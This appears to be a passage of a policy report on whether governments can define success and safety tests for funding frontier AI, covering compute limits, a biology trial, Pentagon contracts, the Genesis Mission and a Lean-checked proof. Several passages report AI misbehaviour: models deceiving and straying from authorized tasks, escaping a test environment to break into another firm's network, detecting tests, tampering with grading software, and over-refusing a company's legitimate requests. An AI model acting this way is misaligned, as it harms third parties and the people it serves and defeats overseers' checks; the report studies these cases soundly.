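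OpenAI has rated two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity. The 2025 version of its safety framework reserved that rating for models able, for example, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). Both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though with their safeguards off, no defenders responding and some extra access from a setup error. So an outside tester can confirm that a model has reached a cyber threshold. Reaching it did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI's thresholds mostly trigger stronger safeguards.

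A company's own standards can still lead it to withhold a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters.

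This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give its own product a failing grade, but weaker evidence that a buyer could rely on the standard, because OpenAI could rewrite it next year. A contract could name the version in force on the day of signing, but the seller would still have written the test and would usually grade it.

### Why is there no figure like 50 percent?

A vaccine is meant to prevent one disease, so the FDA could count cases of that disease. A general-purpose model has no single use, and one ability can both prevent and cause the same harm. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps both the developers who repair them and the attackers who use them to break in.

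The senators' letter describes a case of this from July 2026. OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broken into another company's network, without being instructed to. That company used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests. A test that rewarded refusals would have given the American models a high safety score, even though their refusals hindered the company's investigation.

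The worst harms are also too rare to measure by testing. If a tester tries a model *n* times and sees no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model gives a seriously harmful answer less than once in 10 million requests would therefore take about 30 million tests without a failure. If people sent the model a billion requests a day, that rate would still allow up to 100 seriously harmful answers daily. Vaccine trials avoided this problem because COVID-19 was common.

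The 30 million tests would also have to resemble what real users do. Many attackers would try requests that no tester had thought of, or connect the model to tools that the tester did not have. A model that fails at a dangerous task in testing might still succeed for someone with better instructions or more patience. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to get better at detecting tests.

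Even a good test may soon become too easy for new models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the UK institute's small, weakly defended practice network. Eight months later, OpenAI's models were beating the institute's hardest practice network, at a median cost of $168 a run for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some of the missing standards may just need more work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal for governing frontier AI and found that the proposal's main requirements depended on evaluation methods that did not exist yet. Measures of self-improvement and loss of control did not exist either. The institute thought that developing these methods and measures would take several years.

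### A randomized trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) is the best counterexample, and its design is much like a vaccine trial's. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. The tasks together represented the main steps of building a virus from its genetic material.

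The endpoint, which the researchers had fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed the whole core set of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant. People with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though these differences could also have been due to chance. For example, 69 percent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without AI.

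Researchers can measure how much a model helps novices with one hazard. An agency could turn this measurement into a pass mark modeled on the FDA's, for example that AI must not double the success rate, even at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. The mid-2025 models would have failed that test. People with AI succeeded 0.8 times as often as people without it, but there were only nine successes in all, so an ordinary interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, and the results are compatible with AI nearly tripling a novice's chances.

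A larger trial would fix that. If AI made no difference and about 6.6 percent of novices succeeded anyway, researchers would need roughly 1,200 participants for a 90 percent chance of meeting the rule. That is eight times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and each would need weeks of supervised laboratory time. Such a trial would be expensive, but it would cost much less than a frontier model. The delay is a bigger problem. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025, and developers had released better models by the time the results came out.

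The trial also did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who are more likely to make a novel weapon, or whether it helps anyone obtain materials and spread a disease. It did not cover hacking or loss of control. Somebody would still have to decide how much help is too much. Doubling the chance of success adds 1 percentage point if the chance starts at 1 percent, but 40 points if it starts at 40 percent. The acceptable figure also depends on how many people are trying.

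### Limits on computing power

A capability ceiling is a level of ability that a program must not exceed. Since nobody can measure general ability well, many proposals use the computing power that goes into training. For a typical language model, the number of operations is roughly:

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens of training text)

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are short pieces of text. Training a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁶ operations. With 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at a realistic 40 percent of full speed, the training would take about five months. Inspectors could count the chips and check their records, so computing power is much easier to verify than intelligence.

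Several American proposals use the figure of 10²⁶, usually to trigger extra duties rather than to set a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act uses it to define a frontier model. So does a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would have the Energy Department test such models and bar companies that don't comply from deploying them, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This made a 10²⁶ threshold look badly out of date. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that the figure also covers the training that follows a model's first pass through its text, and called this very bad news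 for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

Both bills would therefore miss some of the leading models of 2026. Lowering the limit once would not solve the problem, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the amount needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. To keep covering models of the same ability, a limit would have to fall sixfold every year, and it would eventually cover ordinary companies and universities. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold by regulation, but not lower it.

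Computing power is still useful as a first filter. An agency could look closely at every company with enough chips to train a frontier model, however the company used them. But a computing limit in a contract would not cap the ability of the model being funded.

### Limits on training loss

Two weeks before Kaplan's article, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit tied more closely to capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a form of training loss where lower is better. They would agree not to pass a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity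 of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

Developers may be moving too fast for such a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A developer would have taken eleven months to cross Pachocki's window at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

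Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic uses more tokens for each word than OpenAI does, which makes its loss per token look lower. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides the page into 1,400 tokens and the other into 1,750. Their losses per token are 0.71 and 0.57, so only the second falls below a limit of 0.68. Measuring loss per character, on a text that neither company had seen, would remove this difference.

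Kaplan raises a more serious drawback, which is that this loss does not reflect later training. A developer could stop just short of the limit and then use later training to make the model more capable.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no scale with equal units, as temperature has in degrees Celsius. This matters less for a capability limit than for a prize, because officials enforcing a limit only need to know whether a model is above or below it. They would still be guessing how much danger lay just above the limit.

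### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI.

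Congress could turn the public condition into a test by requiring, for example, 60 percent approval in two national polls a year apart, using a question it had fixed beforehand. A survey could also measure scientific consensus, but the result would depend heavily on who counted as a scientist. It would be hard to decide whether to include employees of AI companies, who know the most about the models but also have the most to gain from building them.

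Both conditions depend on what people believe about a system. Most scientists would want evidence before they agreed, but there is no accepted experiment that could provide it. Tests on weaker models might not carry over to a much stronger one, and testing the stronger model requires building it first. Pachocki's condition is easier to check because researchers can test whether a new monitoring method works on existing models.

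A ban also needs a way to tell in advance that a project will produce superintelligence, which again raises the issue of limits on computing power and loss. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill relies on warning signs from testing. If tests suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise, the Energy Department would develop options that could include nationalization, according to Biometric Update. The bill does not specify what test result would count as a warning sign.

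Until lawmakers write the details of the statement's demand, a contract has nothing to cite. The statement's supporters could fairly reply that the demand is about who bears the burden of proof, and that lawmakers can write the details later.

### Would partial standards be enough?

A buyer could list in the contract the few protections it cares about most and check those, without having to define safety in general. The FDA's vaccine standard was also partial, since it did not require a vaccine to stop transmission.

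Security is the strongest candidate for a standard that a contract could cite. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of protection for a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. The first level should stop amateurs, and the fifth should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. A contract could require the fourth level and pay experts to attempt a theft, regardless of the model's purpose or design.

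| Requirement | How an inspector could check it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights against attackers of a stated skill | Review the defenses and try to steal the weights | Harm by paying customers |
| Keep help with one hazard below a set level | A trial like that of Hong and colleagues | Other hazards, and later versions of the model |
| Monitor a set share of what AI agents do inside the company | Compare a sample of the agents' actions with the monitoring records | Bad actions that the monitors see but do not recognize |
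| Report serious incidents within a few days | Compare the reports with internal records | Incidents that nobody noticed |

Companies have begun measuring some of these. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research its systems do on their own, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development process in ways that auditors can verify.

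Other proposals would have the government write the requirements. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wants binding federal standards and government examiners to enforce them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes federal hazard levels for AI within six months, each with its own safeguards. The levels would be modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Biosafety levels are an encouraging example because officials assign them without calculating the exact chance that a germ will escape. But they cover known germs in known kinds of laboratory, and officials can take years to revise them. AI hazard levels would have to cover abilities that nobody had seen when the levels were published.

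A contract could handle part of this by requiring new tests whenever the company makes a substantial change to the model. It would also have to settle who pays for the tests, and what happens if a model passes in March but fails in June because attackers have learned something new. The FDA can withdraw an emergency authorization if new evidence emerges, so a buyer of AI could reasonably ask for a similar right. The company would then want payment for the months when the model met the terms.

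These standards would be enough for the government to decide which models to refuse, but not which ones to pay for, because even a spam filter would meet every requirement in the table if it was well guarded, gave no help with weapons and had no incidents to report.

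## What has the US government paid for in AI, and how did it define success?

The US government has paid for a good deal of AI without an agreed target or safety standard. Most of the money has gone to people using existing models, and officials have usually paid for work whether or not it succeeds. The clearest exception was a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) contest that scored teams on a test and gave prizes to the best.

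| Program | What the government offered | Test | Who judged | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department agreements, 2025 | Up to $200 million for each of four developers | None in the announcement | The department | Wider use of existing models |
| Genesis Mission, from 2025 | Research awards, computing and data | Some numerical goals, often without a baseline | The Energy Department | Wider use of AI in science |
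| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025 | Prizes for software that finds and repairs security flaws | Points for finding and repairing planted flaws | DARPA | New uses for existing models |
| Permits, land and power | Faster approval and federal sites | Conditions on the site, not the model | Permitting agencies | Faster development of new models |

### The Defense Department's agreements

In July 2025 the Defense Department announced awards of up to $200 million each to the frontier developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said the aim was to "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas" (CDAO, 2025). An agentic system carries out a series of steps by itself, such as checking maintenance records, identifying a missing part and drafting an order for it. Breaking Defense (2025) presented the awards as the next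 step after generative AI, which a Pentagon task force had studied for almost 18 months.

The announcement states no test of success. It emphasizes the department's adoption of AI, which officials could measure by counting users, but the count would rise even if the tools saved nobody any time. A usable criterion would have to name a task, such as planning supply deliveries with fewer errors than experienced staff make. The agreements may set milestones of this kind. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes them as two-year contracts for prototypes.

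The government also doesn't have to spend up to a contract's ceiling. When the department signed with OpenAI in June 2025, it committed just under $2 million, or 1 percent of the ceiling. It used the same kind of prototype agreement that the Army had used with Pfizer. But the Army had promised Pfizer a price for authorized doses, while OpenAI could earn the other $198 million only if officials chose to order more work.

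The department has mostly used models that the companies were developing anyway. In December 2025 it put Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, an internal service for its staff, and it later added models from xAI and OpenAI. Little is public about how much of the combined $800 million it has spent.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The department's relationship with Anthropic broke down in early 2026 over how the military could use the company's model, Claude, not over how well the model worked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute based on the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On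 February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar terms. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The department thought the law, not a supplier, should determine what the military may do. Amodei argued that models were not yet reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from data that officials can legally buy.

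A test could have narrowed the disagreement about weapons. For example, the two sides could have agreed to let Claude select targets once it made fewer errors in trials than trained soldiers. No measurement could have settled the disagreement about surveillance, because a more accurate model would make surveillance more effective and give Anthropic more reason to object.

On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2.

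The department had issued parallel designations under different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in courts in California and Washington. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

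On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also warned that companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

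The majority's concern about influence would not have arisen with a vaccine, because Pfizer could not alter a dose after delivering it. An AI developer usually keeps updating its model, so a contract has to address who controls the model after delivery as well as whether it works. Future bidders will also have noticed that the department changed its standard terms about six months into a two-year agreement.

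### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, with an order on November 24, 2025. The Energy Department leads it, using its 17 national laboratories and their supercomputers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared it to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to the American Institute of Physics.

Those programs had an endpoint that anyone could recognize. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the Genesis Mission's overall goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. That requires growth of about 7 percent a year, but the goal has no unit of measurement. Papers per researcher would be easy to count but also easy to inflate, because AI can write papers.

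Most of the deadlines in the Genesis Mission executive order are for administrative tasks. The Energy Department had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges, 90 days to identify available computing resources, and 120 days to choose the first datasets. Within 270 days, or by August 21, 2026, it had to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" for at least one challenge, according to the order's text on govinfo, a government archive. Only this last deadline involves a working product, and it requires only an attempt to demonstrate one. The order also could not provide new funding or legal authority, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) note in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*.

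#### The challenges

The first list, published in February 2026 in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, had 26 challenges. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says they were largely drawn from research already under way at the national laboratories. That gave the mission a head start, as earlier research had for Operation Warp Speed, but it also makes the mission's own contribution harder to identify. The department's *Genesis Mission* gives a later list of 33 challenges, to which more than 15 agencies contributed.

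Power Magazine said the February list had "specific, measurable targets", and some entries include numbers. The aim for the electricity grid is to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve cost and reliability by at least 10 percent. Brookhaven National Laboratory, one of the department's laboratories, gives the cost and reliability figure as "up to 10 percent". A 2 percent improvement would meet Brookhaven's version of the target but not the department's, so a contract could not use the target until someone had decided which version was right.

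Another challenge is to halve drug development time within ten years, "doubling the number of drug-based treatments". Halving the time wouldn't by itself double the number. Suppose 50 successful drugs enter development each year and take ten years to reach patients. If the time falls to five years, patients get a one-time burst of drugs that would have arrived later, and then 50 a year again. To double the yearly number permanently, companies would have to start developing more drugs or have fewer fail.

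#### Could anyone measure success?

The nuclear energy challenge is among the most specific. It aims to make schedules for new reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than 50 percent. Operating costs are easy to check because power companies keep accounts, but the schedule target needs a baseline. A reactor that began operating at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 took about ten years to build. Halving that would mean five years, which Chinese builders often achieve without the Genesis Mission, but halving five years would be a breakthrough.

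An evaluator would also have to separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as simpler licensing rules. The Department of Energy ties this challenge to quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, which is easy to measure but depends on far more than AI. Success could therefore be measured in principle, but probably not soon enough to help officials decide payments. The mission's largest project in July 2026 was a three-year, $60 million investment in nuclear energy. It will probably end before anyone has used its tools to plan and build a large reactor, so officials will have to judge it on intermediate results, such as how long it takes to prepare a license application.

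"Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos" gives no figures. It calls for AI that learns from particle collisions, nuclear decays and surveys of the universe together. The AI might speed up analysis "by orders of magnitude", identify anomalies and propose new theories consistent with all the data. Officials could test the speedup by giving the AI and a team of physicists the same dataset and timing both. Judging the theories would be harder, because physicists can already write down many that fit existing data, for example by adding a particle too heavy for any current machine to produce. Finding out which is right can take decades. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and experiments found it in 2012. A prize for a theory that fits the data would therefore be too easy to win. If the prize required the theory to be correct, it might not pay out for 50 years.

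The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* calls the challenges "stress tests" for the mission's shared computing platform. For that purpose they only need to be difficult and varied, so the department may not need either challenge to work as a test of success.

#### The $5 billion and the 278 projects

On July 22, 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. The Energy Department announced the mission's first 278 projects the same day. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that the $5 billion was for those projects, which would average $18 million each. But the department had announced $293 million for the competition that selected them (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects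 Selected*, Department of Energy, 2026), which is only about $1 million each. The rest of the $5 billion must be for other work.

Some of the money may also replace other research spending. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. Zhang wrote that Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it.

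The department chose the 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications by judging proposals, before anyone had results. This is push funding, as in the earlier crash programs. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. Selection only opened negotiations, and the department could still withdraw.

Companies also give the researchers access to AI models. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) reports that companies contribute to the mission hoping to earn revenue later. Like Pfizer, they are taking a risk, but they have no promised price and no test that would entitle them to payment.

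#### The October initiatives

On October 8, 2026, the administration held a science summit and launched the initiatives described in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). That day, the Energy Department announced 12 larger Genesis awards totaling $159 million, or about $13 million each. It also chose six smaller projects and put the mission's first-year total at 297. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes each of the larger awards.

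One of them has a target that can be checked. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, to help train models that could lead to hardier crops. An inspector could count the structures, though researchers short of time might add the easiest ones first. Most of the others have looser aims. For example, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology will combine AI with supercomputer calculations to "dramatically accelerate" discoveries in particle physics.

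Some of these projects will produce new specialized models. They may make AI much more useful to scientists, but none of the awards named in the announcement is for building a more capable general-purpose model.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's contest is an example of a scored test for AI. Announced in 2023, it challenged teams to build systems that could find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Hospitals and power companies depend on such software, but much of it is free and maintained by volunteers, so few customers were likely to pay for the repairs.

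DARPA combined push and pull funding. It offered seven small companies up to $1 million each to take part. After a semifinal in August 2024, seven finalists received $2 million each, and the top three teams in the August 2025 final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The total was up to $29.5 million, about three-quarters of it for results.

The organizers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew many of the answers in advance. To prove that it had found a flaw, a system had to produce an input that triggered it. A repair had to block that input without breaking the program's normal functions. In the final, a proven flaw was worth up to 2 points and a repair up to 6, with fewer points for slower answers. DARPA then multiplied the points by an accuracy factor:

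1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Here *r* is the share of a team's submissions that were correct. A team kept 94 percent of its points if half its submissions were correct, but only 34 percent if a tenth were. This penalty matters in practice because false reports waste the time of the people who maintain the software.

Team Atlanta, a group led by Georgia Tech researchers, won the final. Together the finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. These are the best evidence that the test measured something useful, since a team could not have found them by learning how DARPA plants flaws.

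DARPA revised its scoring between the semifinal and the final, so teams did not know the exact test when they started. But because it ranked the teams, it did not have to predict how good AI would be two years later. A ranking produces a winner even if every entry is poor. DARPA could accept that risk for a $4 million prize, but it would be much harder to accept for $4 billion.

The contest also did little to speed up the development of frontier models. Teams built their systems around commercial models, with free credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. DARPA specified a task for AI and let the teams choose their models.

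### Help with land, permits and power

A government can speed up frontier AI by making data centers easier to build, which doesn't require testing a model. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a White House web page, lists a July 2025 order to speed up federal permits for data centers. The order covers AI facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, a threshold an engineer can verify. The same month, the Energy Department offered land at four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked federal energy regulators to write rules for connecting large users to the grid faster.

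Such help can be worth more to a developer than a contract. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a data center that sits idle for six months for lack of power. If its capital costs 10 percent a year, the delay costs $500 million, two and a half times the ceiling of a Pentagon agreement. The chips also lose value as better ones come out. Officials who connected the data center on time would save the company that money without defining AGI or safety.

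Delays of this kind are common. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that in November 2026 the International Energy Agency named slow grid connections as one limit on data center growth. Officials still have to consider the effects on neighbors, including noise, water use and electricity bills, but they have long judged those effects for factories and power stations.

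The government gets no say over the model in return unless it adds conditions to the permit or lease. A company could use a data center on federal land to train a better scientific model or generate advertisements.

### How much could a contract add?

In a securities filing of November 2, 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the previous quarter was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, it earned the full value of its Pentagon agreement in just over a day.

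| Public money | Amount | Compared with Anthropic's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge prizes | $29.5 million | 0.003% |
| One Defense Department agreement, at its ceiling | $200 million | 0.02% |
| Genesis Mission, as of July 2026 | $5 billion | 0.6% |
| Operation Warp Speed, as planned in 2020 | $18 billion | 2% |
| One year of a program on Apollo's scale (0.4% of the economy) | About $125 billion | 14% |

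The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's commitments run for years and also pay for serving customers. But it leaves out every other developer.

More money also buys less time than one might expect. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, multiplying a developer's computing power by *x* saves roughly this many years:

ln(*x*) ÷ ln(6)

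Adding 1 percent to a developer's computing power would save about two days, and doubling it would save four and a half months. These figures are probably too high, because developers are buying more chips each year anyway, which shortens the time they would take without the contract. If chips or electricity are scarce, a subsidy for one company may mostly take them away from another.

In 2020 vaccine companies manufactured early because the government paid them to, but frontier AI developers are already spending heavily on more capable models without public money. Unless a government contract for general ability were enormous, it would mostly pay for work they would do anyway.

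Government funding could add much more where companies have little reason to invest. In *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang argue that markets neglect uses of AI such as checking whether published studies are reliable, or investigating treatments that nobody can patent. They also doubt that companies will invest enough in defenses against misuse. They estimate that AI safety research received roughly $100 million a year. Spending the maximum value of a single Pentagon agreement on that research over two years would have doubled its annual funding.

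## Can the state set a test without deciding what gets built?

In Operation Warp Speed, officials named the disease, the outcome (fewer people falling ill) and the number of doses. They also picked the technologies and companies. The companies mostly decided the rest, such as each vaccine's ingredients and dose size.

This division worked because everyone agreed on what a vaccine was for, so only the method was left open. A general-purpose AI model has no single use. If officials write a functional specification for one, companies can still choose the chips, training data and software, but officials will have decided what the model should be good at. Companies normally make that choice themselves, and it is the one that matters most to users.

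### Does the test choose the product?

A test has more influence on an AI model than on a vaccine because developers can train the model on the test itself, or on a close imitation. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works because an automatic test can be run millions of times. Pfizer couldn't develop its vaccine this way, because a single result took a trial of several months.

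A test of general ability also has to fix how much each skill counts. Suppose one model scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in medicine, and another scores 70 and 75. The first has the higher total only if mathematics counts for more than 43 percent. Equal weights would therefore favor the first model, and they are no more neutral than any others. Developers would also respond to the weights. If the two subjects count equally but an extra point in medicine costs three times as much as one in mathematics, a company paid for its total score will work on mathematics until gains there become more expensive.

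*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes a similar complaint about safety work, arguing that commercial pressure has turned alignment into "a product metric" and drawn attention away from evidence that developers have trouble controlling their models. It offers no measurements to support this, but one would expect it when a company can improve a score more easily than what the score is meant to measure.

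The best reply is that skills carry over from one task to another. In a talk titled *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described a general-purpose AI that had no special training in proving theorems but rewrote the file compression library zlib in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It then proved the new code correct for every possible input. If a model can do that without training for it, a test of one skill may reward a good deal of general ability. But officials could not count on this, because a developer who knows the test can also train for it directly.

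The size of the contract also matters. Anthropic is unlikely to redesign Claude for a Pentagon agreement worth about a day of its revenue. But a contract large enough to speed up a whole company's work could also change what it works on. Officials could avoid this by paying only for what customers already want, but companies are building that anyway.

### A computer-checked proof

Mathematics has a test that leaves the method almost completely open. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

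They applied four criteria that a mathematics blog, the Xena Project, had published eight days before the proof came out:

1. *The statement is the right one.* Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. *The code proves that statement and not a similar one.* Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's.
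4. *The proof is valid.* Several checking programs, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages, accepted it.

None of this depends on who found the proof or how. The test is very hard to cheat. The checkers worked from an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files. Two of the checkers come with a proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. A model could not pass by tampering with the grading software, as OpenAI's o3 had tried to do in METR's tests.

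No one had to trust Anthropic, either. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported compiling all 175,187 files on the University of Waterloo's computers. A separately written checker then found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems that the result depends on. Outsiders can rarely check a government contractor's work this thoroughly in a day.

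The first criterion still required human judgment. A computer can confirm that a proof matches a statement, but not that the statement captures what people meant. Mathematicians had long agreed on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, but software buyers seldom have such an exact specification. A buyer might ask for a compression program with a proof that compressing any file and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged would meet that specification. The buyer would also have to specify how much smaller the files should become, and for which kinds of file. Nobody has managed to specify "generally intelligent" with that precision.

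The test also didn't require anyone to understand the proof. Rubinstein wrote a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of November 22 reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which the guide itself proved outright. On November 25 the proof still lacked a definitive explanation for human readers and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). The institute has offered $1 million for a proof since 2000. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, which comes closer to requiring understanding than a check in Lean does.

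#### Would paying for proofs speed up general models?

The Clay prize is pull funding with a very clear test, but it is unlikely to have motivated Anthropic, whose revenue matched the prize money every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Even a $1 billion prize would be less than a week of the company's revenue, and the government would have to find theorems worth that much.

Such prizes are better suited to software, because a proof that a bank's code is free of a certain kind of flaw is valuable in itself. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes similar work for the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports a cryptocurrency network. The researchers translated cryptographic code already in use into Lean and had AI systems prove that it met mathematical specifications. Lean checked every proof, so a mistake by the AI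 could not make bad code look correct.

But the systems in that project, Aristotle and Aleph, were AI provers, tools for finding proofs. De Moura's example shows that a general-purpose model can do similar work, and a buyer who pays by the proof has no reason to care which one a company uses. The money would therefore go to whichever was cheaper. The government could require a general-purpose model, but then it would be specifying the design, and officials would again have to define "general-purpose".

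Paying for proofs might help general models indirectly. A large public collection of unproved theorems and software specifications would give every developer a reliable score to train on, and some of the improvement might carry over to other kinds of reasoning, though how much is uncertain. A government that bought proofs on a large scale could be fairly sure of getting safer software, but much less sure of getting better general models sooner.

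### Who would choose?

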